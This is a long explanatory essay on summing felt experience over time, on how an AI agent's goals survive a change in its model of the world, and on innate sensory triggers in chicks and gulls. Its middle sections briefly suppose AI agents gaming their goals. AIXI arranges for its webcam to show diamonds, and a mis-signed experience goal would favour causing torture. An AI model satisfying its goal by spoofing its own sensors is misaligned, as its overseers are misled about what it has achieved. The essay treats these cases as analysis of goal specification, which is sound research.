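Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13, yet the later rating had a correlation of only 0.03 with duration, compared with 0.67 with the peak-end average. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before. Patients who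 had the extended procedure remembered the whole experience as less bad than the other patients did.

These results are not evidence against the integral, because the experiments measured how people remember pain and which pain they choose to repeat, while the integral is a proposal about how much pain there was. If the peak-end average were the true measure of an episode, 30 extra seconds of pain would have made the cold-water trial better. That conflicts with conditions 1 and 2, even without condition 3, and with people's judgments when they see both options together. In unpublished experiments, participants who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always chose the short one.

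Kahneman later lost faith in moment utility as a goal. Mitrouchev quotes a 2018 interview in which Kahneman said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, judged by what they remember and the story they tell, more than they want to be happy from moment to moment. This is a claim about what people want, which need not be what is best for them. Mitrouchev thinks there is too little evidence that choices and experiences diverge, and suggests that economists may have to go back to judging welfare by choices. The experiments cover a narrow range, since the episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasure with pain.

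### Does the order matter?

Under the three conditions, only the time spent at each level of feeling matters, so rearranging the moments of a life leaves its total unchanged. Mitrouchev objects that a beer after a football match is better than a beer before it. In his example, John rates the match 6 and the beer 7 when the match comes first, for a total of 13. When the beer comes first, he rates the beer 5 and the match −3, because he has to run on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

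Kahneman replies that the integral adds up feelings, not events. Swapping the events changed how John feels during each, and the totals of 13 and 2 already reflect this. The reply succeeds against the football example. A real counterexample would need two lives with the same feelings in a different order, one rising from misery to joy and the other the reverse. Anyone who thinks the rising life is better just because of that order has to reject condition 3.

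People might also want to give some times more weight than others. Mitrouchev imagines a worker who cares less about feeling bad when getting up in the morning than about feeling good while playing with the cat in the evening. Derek Parfit argued that such preferences need a reason. He described a man who doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a much milder pain on a Wednesday. Discounting the morning merely because it is the morning seems just as arbitrary. If getting up doesn't feel very bad, its moment utility should already be closer to zero before any weighting.

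### Where does an episode end?

Kahneman's reply about order works only if moment utility includes everything that affects how a person feels at the time. Read doubts that researchers can measure this. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Kahneman thought a single number from good to bad was a "tolerable oversimplification" of such mixtures.

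Read also worries that an episode's effects continue after it ends. He had a painful colonoscopy as a PhD student and still doubles up in fear when he remembers it. Suppose extending the procedure adds a minute at −2, but the gentler ending spares the patient 20 minutes of dread at −1 over the following years. The extension makes the procedure worse by 2 but the patient's life as a whole better by 18. Read couldn't think of any episode that would contribute the same amount to every life, and concluded that people may be able to apply the integral with confidence only to entire lives, which nobody can yet measure.

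This is a serious problem for researchers who want to show that someone made a bad choice, but less so for the integral as a definition, since a life can have a total that nobody knows. Researchers can also sometimes tell how the missing effects would change a comparison. In the cold-water study, relief was more intense after the short trial, so including the aftermath would have made the long trial look even worse.

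Read also suggests that Vincent van Gogh might have preferred his life of struggle to a happy but unremarkable one. This is an objection to hedonism itself, so better measurement wouldn't answer it. Kahneman and colleagues had allowed for it by limiting their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" makes experience the relevant standard.

### The zero point and other people

Mitrouchev doubts that the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant feelings stays fixed, because someone who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may stop enjoying tuna. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the things that feel neutral can change while the neutral feeling remains the same. But people's reports of that feeling could still be slightly off, and small errors add up. If a person reports 0 when the true level is −0.1, the error over a year of 16-hour days equals about 58 hours at −10.

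Skyrms and Narens define zero differently, as the level at which a period of time is worth exactly as much as not having it. Condition 1 makes the two definitions agree, but someone who would rather have a bland hour than no hour would deny that they do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the related problem of how reliably anyone can tell whose life as a whole falls below zero.

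Wherever the zero is, a long enough life just above it adds up to more than a short, wonderful one. Eighty years at +10 come to 800, and a life at +0.01 passes 800 after 80,000 years. Skyrms and Narens agreed that this follows when a reader of their paper pointed it out, but they doubted that Bentham would have minded. Bentham recommended contemplative pleasures partly because they can last a long time.

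Adding up the experiences of different people is harder, because a ratio scale leaves each person's unit arbitrary. Skyrms and Narens give an example in which Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 from A and 3 from B. Both options total 7. If Peter's scale uses a unit a hundredth of the size, the totals become 502 for A and 403 for B, although nobody's feelings have changed. Multiplying the two people's utilities avoids this problem, because B has the higher product on both the original scale (12 to 10) and the new one (1,200 to 1,000). But multiplication fails when some people have more pleasure than pain and others have the reverse. Skyrms and Narens found no sensible way to combine the two groups.

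Kahneman and colleagues thought that people share a common scale. In the Toronto study, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute, and the peak-end averages of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. This shows that observers can predict what patients will report, but the correlation would be just as high if some patients felt everything twice as intensely and described it in the same words as the others. *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, which derives a similar integral from the intensity of preferences, needs an additional ethical postulate to sum across people.

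### Clock time and subjective time

The $dt$ in the integral could refer to clock time or to time as the subject experiences it. *Pleasure and pain are discrete* (Pruss, 2016) compares three lives. Alice feels an unchanging pleasure for one hour. Bob has the same hour twice in a row. Chuck has the same stream of experience as Bob, but at double speed, so he lives for only an hour. Measured by clock time, Chuck's life contains as much pleasure as Alice's. But Pruss's first axiom says that lives with the same stream of experience are equally good hedonically, which makes Chuck's life as good as Bob's.

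To measure subjective time, let $r(t)$ be the number of subjective seconds in each clock second:

$$U_{\text{subj}}=\int_0^T v(t)\,r(t)\,dt$$

One second of experience at −5 adds −5 to the total if $r=1$ and −5,000 if $r=1{,}000$. The choice could matter a great deal for fast digital minds, and perhaps for animals. Humans see a flickering light as steady at about 60 flashes a second, while the threshold for honeybees, dragonflies and flies is between 200 and 350. A report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities puts the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time between species at about 70%.

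*Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) argues that how long an experience lasts should be measured in clock time, because none of the plausible accounts of subjective time seems to explain why subjective time would matter to welfare. On one account, time seems to slow down in an accident because people's thoughts speed up relative to the events around them, but faster thoughts don't in themselves make a pain worse.

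On another account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames mean more subjective time. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. If such a mind has a single unbroken frame while it is awake, counting frames would make eight hours of pain no worse for it than one second. Alternatively, there might be unconscious gaps between frames, which a faster mind fills with more pain. Its pain would then be worse because it takes up more clock time, but only up to a limit. If frames and gaps are equally long, filling every gap only doubles the pain.

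The best argument for subjective time comes from simulations. Suppose a computer replays every detail of a woman's brain activity, once in under an hour and once over several decades. Both lives feel the same, so it seems that their experiences must be equally good. Mogensen answers that whether they are "the same" depends on which moments of the two lives one compares. If two featureless pains have the same intensity, but one lasts one second and the other two, each moment of the shorter pain has an identical counterpart in the longer one, yet the longer pain is still worse.

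The example shows that matching moments don't guarantee equal value, but not that clock time is the right measure. If both minds run at the same speed, the longer pain also has twice the subjective duration. In Simone's case, by contrast, the slow simulation contains no additional thoughts or feelings. Mogensen acknowledges that a better theory of subjective time might still explain why it matters.

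(Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't rule out clock time, although observers moving at different speeds can disagree about how long a pain lasted. They will all agree on what a clock travelling with the sufferer would show.)

### Endless futures and copied minds

Kahneman and colleagues' proof assumes a longest possible duration, whereas Edgeworth wanted to continue the sum into the infinite future. An endless life at +1 and an endless life at +2 both have infinite totals, although the second is better at every moment. Multiplying the value of each moment by $e^{-\delta t}$ gives later moments less weight and makes the totals finite, at $1/\delta$ and $2/\delta$. But it also makes a pain matter less just because it comes later, which Parfit objected to.

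Another possibility is to compare running totals and prefer the life that stays ahead. This gives the right answer for +1 and +2, but it makes order matter again. A life that alternates forever between an hour at +1 and an hour at −1 never has a lower running total than a life with the same alternation starting at −1, and it is often ahead, even though both lives contain endless hours of each kind.

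If minds can be copied, it is also unclear how many integrals to add up. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, there would be no hedonic reason to avoid copying a brain in severe pain. Sharing would also mean that nobody could cause additional pain in an infinite universe, because every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere in it already.

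Bostrom also thought that the number of experiences could be a fraction. Imagine a computer that runs a conscious mind, and make its parts gradually less reliable until their outputs are random. Suppose that by luck they produce the right outputs every time. At one end of this range there is a mind and at the other there isn't, but no small loss of reliability seems enough to make it disappear. Bostrom suggested that the quantity of experience falls smoothly, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind. The total would then be

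$$U=\sum_i w_i\int v_i(t)\,dt$$

where $w_i$ is the quantity of each stream of experience and doesn't have to be a whole number.

Recent work on AI welfare hasn't settled how to weight experiences. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), two copies of an AI with the same commitments have the same interests if welfare depends on goals, but each running copy may count separately if welfare depends on experience. The paper gives no formula for counting them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers counting basic computations instead of individuals, which avoids deciding when a cloned system becomes a new individual. This method would also count a mind running at double speed for one hour the same as one running at normal speed for two. However, an inefficient program would count for more than an efficient one even if both produced the same experience.

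### Maximising all experience

A short post on the forum LessWrong, *A Somewhat Vague Proposal for Grounding Ethics in Physics*, applied the integral to the entire history of the universe. The physicist Max Tegmark had argued that a truly well-defined goal for an AI would specify the arrangement of every particle at the end of time. The poster thought that what happens before then also matters, and proposed maximising "the integral of experience through time".

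The poster guessed that experience comes from change, and wondered how the rate of experience depends on the rate at which entropy (roughly, disorder) increases. If the two rates are proportional, the pace makes no difference, because total experience depends only on the total increase in entropy. Otherwise there might be an ideal pace, like the speed at which a car uses the least fuel per mile.

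The proposal also initially counted all experience as positive. A commenter asked whether the poster would rather be tortured than bored, or spend 1,001 years in hell instead of 1,000 in heaven. If hell and heaven are equally intense, say −10 and +10 per year, ignoring the signs gives hell a total of 10,010 and heaven 10,000. Torture would count as a gain, and easing a victim's pain from −10 to −1 would count as a loss, contrary to condition 2.

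The poster replied that this was why the idea needed refining, and called the question of negative values "a detail". But the sign of the value determines whether an agent with this goal would try to prevent torture or cause it. The poster suggested one refinement, that successful predictions create positive experiences and frustrated expectations create negative ones. Under that rule, a prisoner who correctly predicted every session of torture would have positive experiences.

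## Why do the senses look like a stable foundation for values?

A goal about the physical world depends on a theory of what the world contains, and that theory may turn out to be wrong. De Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises begins with an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent knows classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its programmers can write the goal as a rule about atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not refer to them at all. The rule still needs atoms as its input, so the agent can no longer work out how good any outcome is.

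Physicists could repair this goal by hand, because they know how to define temperature in quantum terms. De Blanc wanted a procedure that an agent could apply by itself. Programmers can only assign utilities to states they understand, usually those of a model they designed. An agent that could never improve on that model wouldn't be very capable, but its programmers may not understand the models it learns later.

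Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and ethics on LessWrong, imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The basic elements of the robot's model are everyday objects that roughly obey school physics, and people and pets with a simple psychology. The robot works well until a prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. Its utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours, but the new model supplies only particles. The coins are still on the floor, but the function returns an error and the robot crashes.

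A programmer could prevent the crash by making the function return zero whenever its input contains no familiar objects, but that could be worse. Suppose an agent wants diamonds, and its utility function counts only diamonds made of classical atoms. It is 99.9% sure that the universe is quantum. Act A would make a million diamonds if the universe is quantum, and act B would make one diamond if it is classical. Act A has an expected utility of 0.999 × 0 = 0, and act B has 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, so the agent chooses act B.

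Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a stranger version of this agent, which can't consider a universe that isn't made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its best explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation.

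People face a milder form of the problem. Wei Dai pointed out that our everyday model of the world treats the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and that our values seem to apply to this model. We think of pain almost as a label attached to a person, although physics contains no such labels. We mostly avoid a crisis by keeping the everyday model and using physics only where it helps, so nobody has to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Wei Dai doubted that this would still work in a future where people could copy or merge their minds.

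### The argument from fixed percepts

An agent with a sensory utility function doesn't have this problem, for the following reason:

1. An agent tests its models by how well they predict its percepts. Any model it might adopt must therefore give probabilities for sequences of percepts.
2. The possible percepts depend on the agent's sensors and not on its theory of the world, so these sequences are the same in every model.
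3. A sensory utility function gives a number to each sequence.
4. The function therefore has a value for every outcome, whichever model the agent adopts.

The difference from a world-based goal is easy to see in the formula for expected utility. Let $M$ be the agent's model, $a$ a course of action, $h$ a history and $x$ a state of the world:

$$EU_{\text{sense}}(a)=\sum_{h}P_M(h\mid a)\,U(h)\qquad\qquad EU_{\text{world}}(a)=\sum_{x\in X_M}P_M(x\mid a)\,W(x)$$

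In the first formula, a new model changes only the probabilities. If a greenhouse keeper's new theory of heat lowers the probability of a "warm" reading from 0.86 to 0.80, the keeper may want to act differently, but "warm" still scores 1. In the second formula, a new model also changes $X_M$, the list of states, and $W$ isn't defined for states that weren't on the old list.

De Blanc gives AIXI as an example of this approach. As evidence against classical physics comes in, AIXI shifts weight from programs that simulate classical physics to ones that simulate quantum physics. It makes the same calculation after every percept, so a scientific revolution requires no special procedure.

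AIXI can do this because its programs may represent the world in any way, as long as they output percepts in the right format. But Arbital observes that this freedom also makes it hard to get AIXI to maximise diamonds instead of reward. Even if one of its programs contained a perfect simulation of every atom on Earth, we would have no general rule for finding those atoms in the program. A builder could ask for pictures of diamonds, but AIXI might then just arrange for its webcam to show some.

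The argument also applies only to sensory utility functions. A felt-experience utility function depends on which states are pleasant or painful, and a new theory of the mind might not include pleasure or pain as basic terms. The fixed format of sensory input is therefore no reason to think felt experience is a more secure foundation for values than atoms.

De Blanc accepts that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same but still rejects sensory goals, because a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. Humans and other animals learn only partly from rewards. A sensory goal avoids the crisis because it never referred to what the builders cared about.

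### Translating the old goal

De Blanc instead proposes keeping the world-based goal and translating it from the agent's old model, $O_0$, to its new one, $O_1$. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action and the world moves to a new state, which determines the probability of each percept. The agent's possible actions and percepts are the same in both models.

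The translation uses a mapping $\phi$ from new states to old ones. A new state may not correspond exactly to any single old state, so $\phi$ gives probabilities. Write $\phi(x\mid y)$ for the probability that it assigns to old state $x$ when the agent is in new state $y$. The new utility function is then an average of the old utilities:

$$U_1(y)=\sum_{x}\phi(x\mid y)\,U_0(x)$$

De Blanc wanted the mapping to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states would make no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close.

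To find a mapping like this, de Blanc adds a second one, $\psi$, which goes from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict what happens when it moves right, for example, in two ways. It can use the new model directly, or it can translate its current state into the old model, make the move there, and translate the result back. A good pair of mappings makes these predictions agree as closely as possible. The same should hold for predictions in the old model and those made by translating into the new model and back, and both models should predict the same percepts.

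Let $T^a$ be the table of where action $a$ leads from each state, and $S$ the table of what the agent senses in each state. De Blanc's method looks for the $\phi$ and $\psi$ that minimise

$$\sum_a\Big[D(T_1^a\,\|\,\psi T_0^a\phi)+D(T_0^a\,\|\,\phi T_1^a\psi)\Big]+D(S_1\,\|\,S_0\phi)+D(S_0\,\|\,S_1\psi)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they match perfectly. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the tables in the printed formula have the wrong dimensions to be multiplied.)

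### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the fourth cell has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

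Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

The program started from random mappings and improved them in small steps until it could find no further improvement. Different starting points led to different results, so de Blanc took the best of ten runs. In the best mapping, the two ends of the new corridor correspond to the two ends of the old one, and new cells 2 and 4 correspond to old cells 2 and 3. The new middle cell corresponds to old cell 2 with a probability of 0.503 and to old cell 3 with a probability of 0.496.

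The table gives the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal. The last two columns apply the same mapping to two other goals: standing in the old third cell, and getting as far right as possible (with old utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3).

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Right end | Old third cell | As far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
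| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal correctly goes to the right end, but the two models don't match as well as this suggests. Suppose the agent moves right from new cell 2 to new cell 3. This translates into a move from cell 2 to cell 3 in the old model. But old cell 3 translates back to new cell 3 with probability only 0.283, and to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The prediction is wrong most of the time, and this move adds $-\ln 0.283\approx 1.26$ to the total that the program was trying to minimise.

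De Blanc observes that an agent can translate a state into the other model and back and nearly recover the original. This is roughly true of the old cells, since the two middle ones come back as themselves about 85% of the time, but the new middle cell does so only 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always becomes one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable when four cells have to represent five. It does no harm here because the agent's utility depends only on the right end, which always comes back as itself.

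### How the senses constrain the translation

The last two terms of de Blanc's formula require the two models to predict the same percepts. For example, an agent might be in a building with two rooms, one red and one blue, where its only action is to go through the door to the other room. It wants to be in the red room. Its model is then replaced with a new one that has the same two rooms. If the mapping between the models only had to get the agent's movements right, it could match the old red room with the new blue one and vice versa, because going through the door always leads to the other room. The agent would then want to be in the blue room. The sensory terms rule out this mapping because the matched rooms are different colors.

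The agent's senses help it identify which room its goal refers to, but the goal is still about the room, not its colour. If someone repainted the red room, an agent whose model included the change would stay there, whereas an agent whose goal was only to see red would leave.

If both rooms looked the same, nothing in the formula would favour either match. Translation is easy in the corridor partly because the agent sees the right end only when standing there. A sensory goal of seeing the right end would therefore have produced the same behaviour without translation. The old third cell is a better test because it looks the same as the old second cell. In that case, the translation makes new cell 4 the best place, but it also gives the middle cell half the value.

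### Well defined but wrong

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. Twenty yes-or-no facts can describe more than a million states, and a mapping between two models of that size would have more than a trillion entries. The method also doesn't cover models whose states vary continuously or that divide time into steps of different lengths. Like the argument for sensory goals, it assumes that the agent's sensors never change, an assumption that fitting a new camera would violate.

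Even a perfect calculation could give the agent the wrong goal. Suppose the programmers sent it to the right end because they thought a charging socket was there, three cells from the left end. In the five-cell corridor, the socket is in cell 4. De Blanc's translation sends the agent to cell 5, because the old utility function specified where the agent should stand without mentioning the socket.

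Translated utilities can also be uneven. In the last column of the table, utility changes by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from cell to cell, although the cells are equally far apart. An agent that wants to go right might prefer even steps, with utilities of 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The old utility function doesn't determine which is better, so the agent would need further preferences about how to extend its values, such as a preference for smooth changes.

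Arbital gives examples in which the choice is clearly about values. An agent that wants diamonds and has just discovered neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. We could know every fact about their brains and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. A mapping from "person" to a particular set of abilities would decide the question without anyone having considered it.

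A sensory utility function never raises questions like these because it doesn't refer to carbon or people. But it can be well defined and still be wrong, as when a jammed thermometer reads "warm" while the plants are cold. Unlike a sensory utility function, a world-based goal gives the agent a reason to care whether the thermometer works.

### Later work on translation

According to Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should start by valuing the new thing in the same way. People who value warmth in the world for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles and despair because there is "really" no heat. The article advises them to keep valuing heat, which is still there in the warm water and is made of moving particles, just as a sock is made of threads.

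This is much like de Blanc's translation, with a person supplying the mapping. It works best when there is one obvious match. If the same people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether to value two different physical things or change their minds about one of them. Arbital admits that consistency doesn't require the rule, because a person who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be equally consistent. But it argues that someone who is still undecided has little reason to choose an outlook in which nothing has value.

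A commenter on Arbital's article about diamonds attributed the whole problem to writing the goal directly into a model of the world. The commenter suggested that an agent could instead learn what "diamond" means from its percepts, and repeat the process when its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about what the word refers to would then update along with its other beliefs. This seems right for ordinary cases, and it is closer to how people cope with new science. But it doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, if nothing the agent has learned from distinguishes one kind of carbon from another.

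Perhaps the agent shouldn't have to value complete physical states at all. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) proposes attaching utilities to events, meaning anything the agent can think about, such as "the plants are warm". Tables and quarks are then on an equal footing, since the agent infers both from its senses. The utilities only have to be consistent when the agent divides an event $E$ into cases where $A$ is true and cases where it isn't:

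$$U(E)=P(A\mid E)\,U(E\wedge A)+P(\neg A\mid E)\,U(E\wedge\neg A)$$

Suppose "the plants are warm" has a utility of 7, and that when the plants are warm, there is a 75% chance that the heater warmed them and a 25% chance that the sun did. Utilities of 6 for heater-warmed plants and 10 for sun-warmed plants would be consistent with this, because 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 7. The keeper could therefore learn a new theory of heat and still value warm plants as before. But utilities of 7 and 7 would also be consistent, so the rule doesn't determine how the keeper should value distinctions that exist only in the new theory. A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that changing ontologies are a real problem, but thought this approach offered only "some hint of a solution". Demski hadn't specified the language in which an agent should express events, or how the agent should revise the utilities of those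 events after new observations.

Other researchers look for concepts that different models must share. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee one agent can translate its concepts into another's, if both make the same predictions about what they can observe.

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) avoids translation by defining each state in terms of what the agent would observe after every possible course of action. If no course of action could reveal a difference between two states, they count as the same state and get the same reward. Any model that predicts percepts contains states of this sort, so the reward is defined in every ontology.

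The reward depends on what the agent could find out, not on what it sees. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and can shape scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but that makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. An agent that wanted to see paperclips would have to keep opening the shutter. Kosoy's agent can keep it closed most of the time, because the hidden paperclips still count.

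Kosoy proved that for any reward function of this kind that also meets some mathematical conditions, there is an experiment that gives an estimate, correct on average, of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Without some such restriction, learning may be impossible, because if two states look the same whatever the agent does but have different rewards, no amount of experience will show the agent which one to aim for. Kosoy saw no reason to think that de Blanc's translated utility functions would always meet the conditions.

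The approach has trouble with anything that happens after the agent's death. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. Suppose we represent the robot's destruction as a single percept that repeats forever. The robot would then receive the same percepts, and so the same reward, whether or not the person survived. It would have no reason to prefer dying to save the person over dying for nothing. Kosoy suggested that the robot could defer to an outside adviser about the value of states in which it no longer exists, but left the details for later work.

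## Do sensory features keep their meaning?

The argument from fixed percepts relies on the format of an agent's input staying the same. A sensory goal keeps serving its purpose only if two other things also stay the same. Suppose a chick needs to stay near its mother, and its goal is to see a hen.

- The format is the set of signals that the chick's eyes can deliver, $E$. Every percept $e_t$ belongs to $E$, whatever the chick believes about the world.
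- The pattern is whatever lets the chick recognise a hen from the front, from the side or from across the yard. Let $g(e)$ be 1 if the chick recognises a hen and 0 if it doesn't. The signal $e$ changes whenever the hen moves, but $g(e)$ should stay at 1.
- The link is the connection between the pattern and what mattered. It is the probability that a hen is really there when the chick recognises one, $P(\text{hen}\mid g(e)=1)$.

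A fixed format guarantees only that a sensory utility function gives a number to every percept. A function that compared each image, pixel by pixel, with one stored picture of a hen would do this, but it would fail to match the same hen once she turned around.

The link can fail even when the format and the pattern hold. Suppose the chick's detector responds equally to hens and cats, as the real one seems to. In a farmyard where the chick meets 50 hens for every cat, 98% of the responses are to hens. In a laboratory where it sees cats and hens equally often, only half are to hens, even though its eyes and detector are the same.

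### How the senses find something constant

A hen 30 cm tall fills about 17 degrees of the chick's view from one metre away, but only about 6 degrees from three metres. To see her as staying the same size, the chick has to allow for the distance:

$$\text{size}\approx\text{angle}\times\text{distance}$$

With angles in radians, this gives 0.3 × 1 m and 0.1 × 3 m, both 30 cm. Psychologists call this size constancy. The angle comes straight from the eye, but the chick has to work out the distance, for example from how the image shifts as the chick walks. Even a simple invariant feature, one that stays the same while the viewpoint changes, can therefore depend on an inference about the world.

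Shape constancy is harder to learn. A baby who turns a mug around sees a handle, then a plain curved side, then the handle again. At first the baby may see only a patch of colour that moves as one piece. The baby can then learn which views follow which, and eventually predict the next view from how far the mug has turned. With object permanence, the baby expects the mug to reappear from behind a cereal box, even though no current percept contains it. Gradual learning, the explanation psychologists used to accept, may not fully account for this, because newborn babies and newly hatched chicks already show some intuitive physics, according to *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*.

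What people learn can also change which features they see in a simple drawing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A commenter on Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), an essay on how genes influence what people care about, describes how researchers tested the illusion in 16 societies in the 1960s. American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among rooms with square corners trains the eye to make this mistake.

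A learned feature is still sensory if the rule for computing it is fixed. Even "the mug is behind the box" can be a function of the agent's history, and any function of histories counts as sensory, however complicated it is. But the rule may change as the agent learns. If the designer freezes it, the function always gives an answer but keeps any mistakes it had at the time. Letting the agent continue to improve the rule can correct those mistakes, but a new theory of the world may then change the score of the same history, a case the argument from fixed percepts doesn't cover.

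### What newly hatched chicks approach

Animals offer a test of how well sensory triggers work, because genes can specify triggers more easily than they can specify facts about the world. Turner explains that the nerve cells carrying signals from the eye lie in predictable places, so genes can build a circuit that connects to them. An animal's idea of its mother forms later, through learning, and no gene can specify in advance which cells will represent it.

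Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks in complete darkness. Each chick then spent six minutes in an 80 cm runway with a different animation at each end. Each animation showed 13 points of light that followed the joints of a walking hen, moved at random, or turned together like a rigid object.

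The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the random or rigid points. They had no preference between the hen and a scrambled version, in which each point moved the same way but was shifted 1 cm from its original position, so that people no longer saw a hen. They also had no preference between the hen and a walking cat, although cats eat chicks. Vallortigara and colleagues concluded that the chicks were responding to a type of motion common to vertebrates, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others don't. This preference is usually good enough in nature, because a newly hatched chick is far more likely to meet its mother than a cat.

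Chicks respond to faces in a similarly broad way. In *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) raised 40 chicks in lit cages but never let them see a face. They then offered each chick a photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled image with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first. Of the time the chicks spent at the two ends of the runway, they spent an average of 71% at the end near the face. Thirteen newborn babies who saw the same kinds of images spent 78% of their looking time on the faces.

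Rosa Salva and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that used stuffed animals. Chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box, but liked a stuffed polecat just as much as the fowl. A hen's head on a rotating box attracted them as much as a whole hen did. The chicks' unlearned template may be little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background.

*Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024) found that female chicks preferred animations of two hens facing each other to animations of two hens back to back, while males had no preference. Researchers have also looked for a preference for slow-moving objects and found none.

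### Imprinting

These preferences steer a chick towards an object, and the chick then imprints on that particular object. Konrad Lorenz hatched goslings that followed him around. According to *Attraction to Motion* (2005), they had imprinted on his boots rather than on him.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this might work, dividing the brain into a part that learns from scratch and an older part with genetically specified circuits. During a critical period, 13 to 16 hours after a gosling hatches, the older part uses a crude test to look for anything like a mother. Whenever something passes, the older part sends a teaching signal to a circuit in the learning part, and the circuit adjusts until it responds strongly to whatever the gosling is seeing. When the period ends, the teaching signals stop and the circuit stops changing. The older part then rewards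 the gosling for being near the object and for planning to get near it.

Lesion experiments support the idea of two separate systems. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a region of the chick forebrain called the IMM. The chicks lost their learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but kept part of their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which they would have tended to approach without any training.

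Byrnes presents the sketch as a plausible guess, and the learned preference may be less permanent than the sketch implies. In a 1988 experiment that Rosa Salva and colleagues describe, chicks imprinted on a red box and later spent time with a stuffed hen. Their preference shifted towards the hen, but chicks that saw the hen first did not shift to the box. The unlearned preference can apparently correct a mistake in imprinting if the chick later encounters something more like a hen.

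### Red spots and giant eggs

Herring gulls have a red spot on their yellow lower beak. When chicks peck at it, the parent regurgitates food. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that in a related species, the yellow-legged gull, the number of pecks closely matches how much the parents feed the chicks. Pecking at the spot is therefore a good way to get fed, as long as the spot is on a parent.

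The biologist Niko Tinbergen tested which features of the beak mattered by showing chicks models with patches of different colours and in different positions. The study became famous for showing that chicks prefer red, but according to a news account reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, the chicks in the original data seemed to prefer other colours. Tinbergen then compared red and black spots, presented equally, and the chicks preferred red. He used this result to calculate a correction for the original data. He was open about this at first, but in his books of 1951 and 1953 he presented the corrected finding as if he had never adjusted it.

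Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment in *Tinbergen revisited*. Other studies also suggest that the trigger is less simple than "red spot". Delius and Thompson found in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* that the preferred colour depends on brightness. Ross-Smith (2009) found in *Pecking response in Lesser Black-backed Gull chicks Larus fuscus* that inexperienced chicks of another species pecked at a wide variety of objects.

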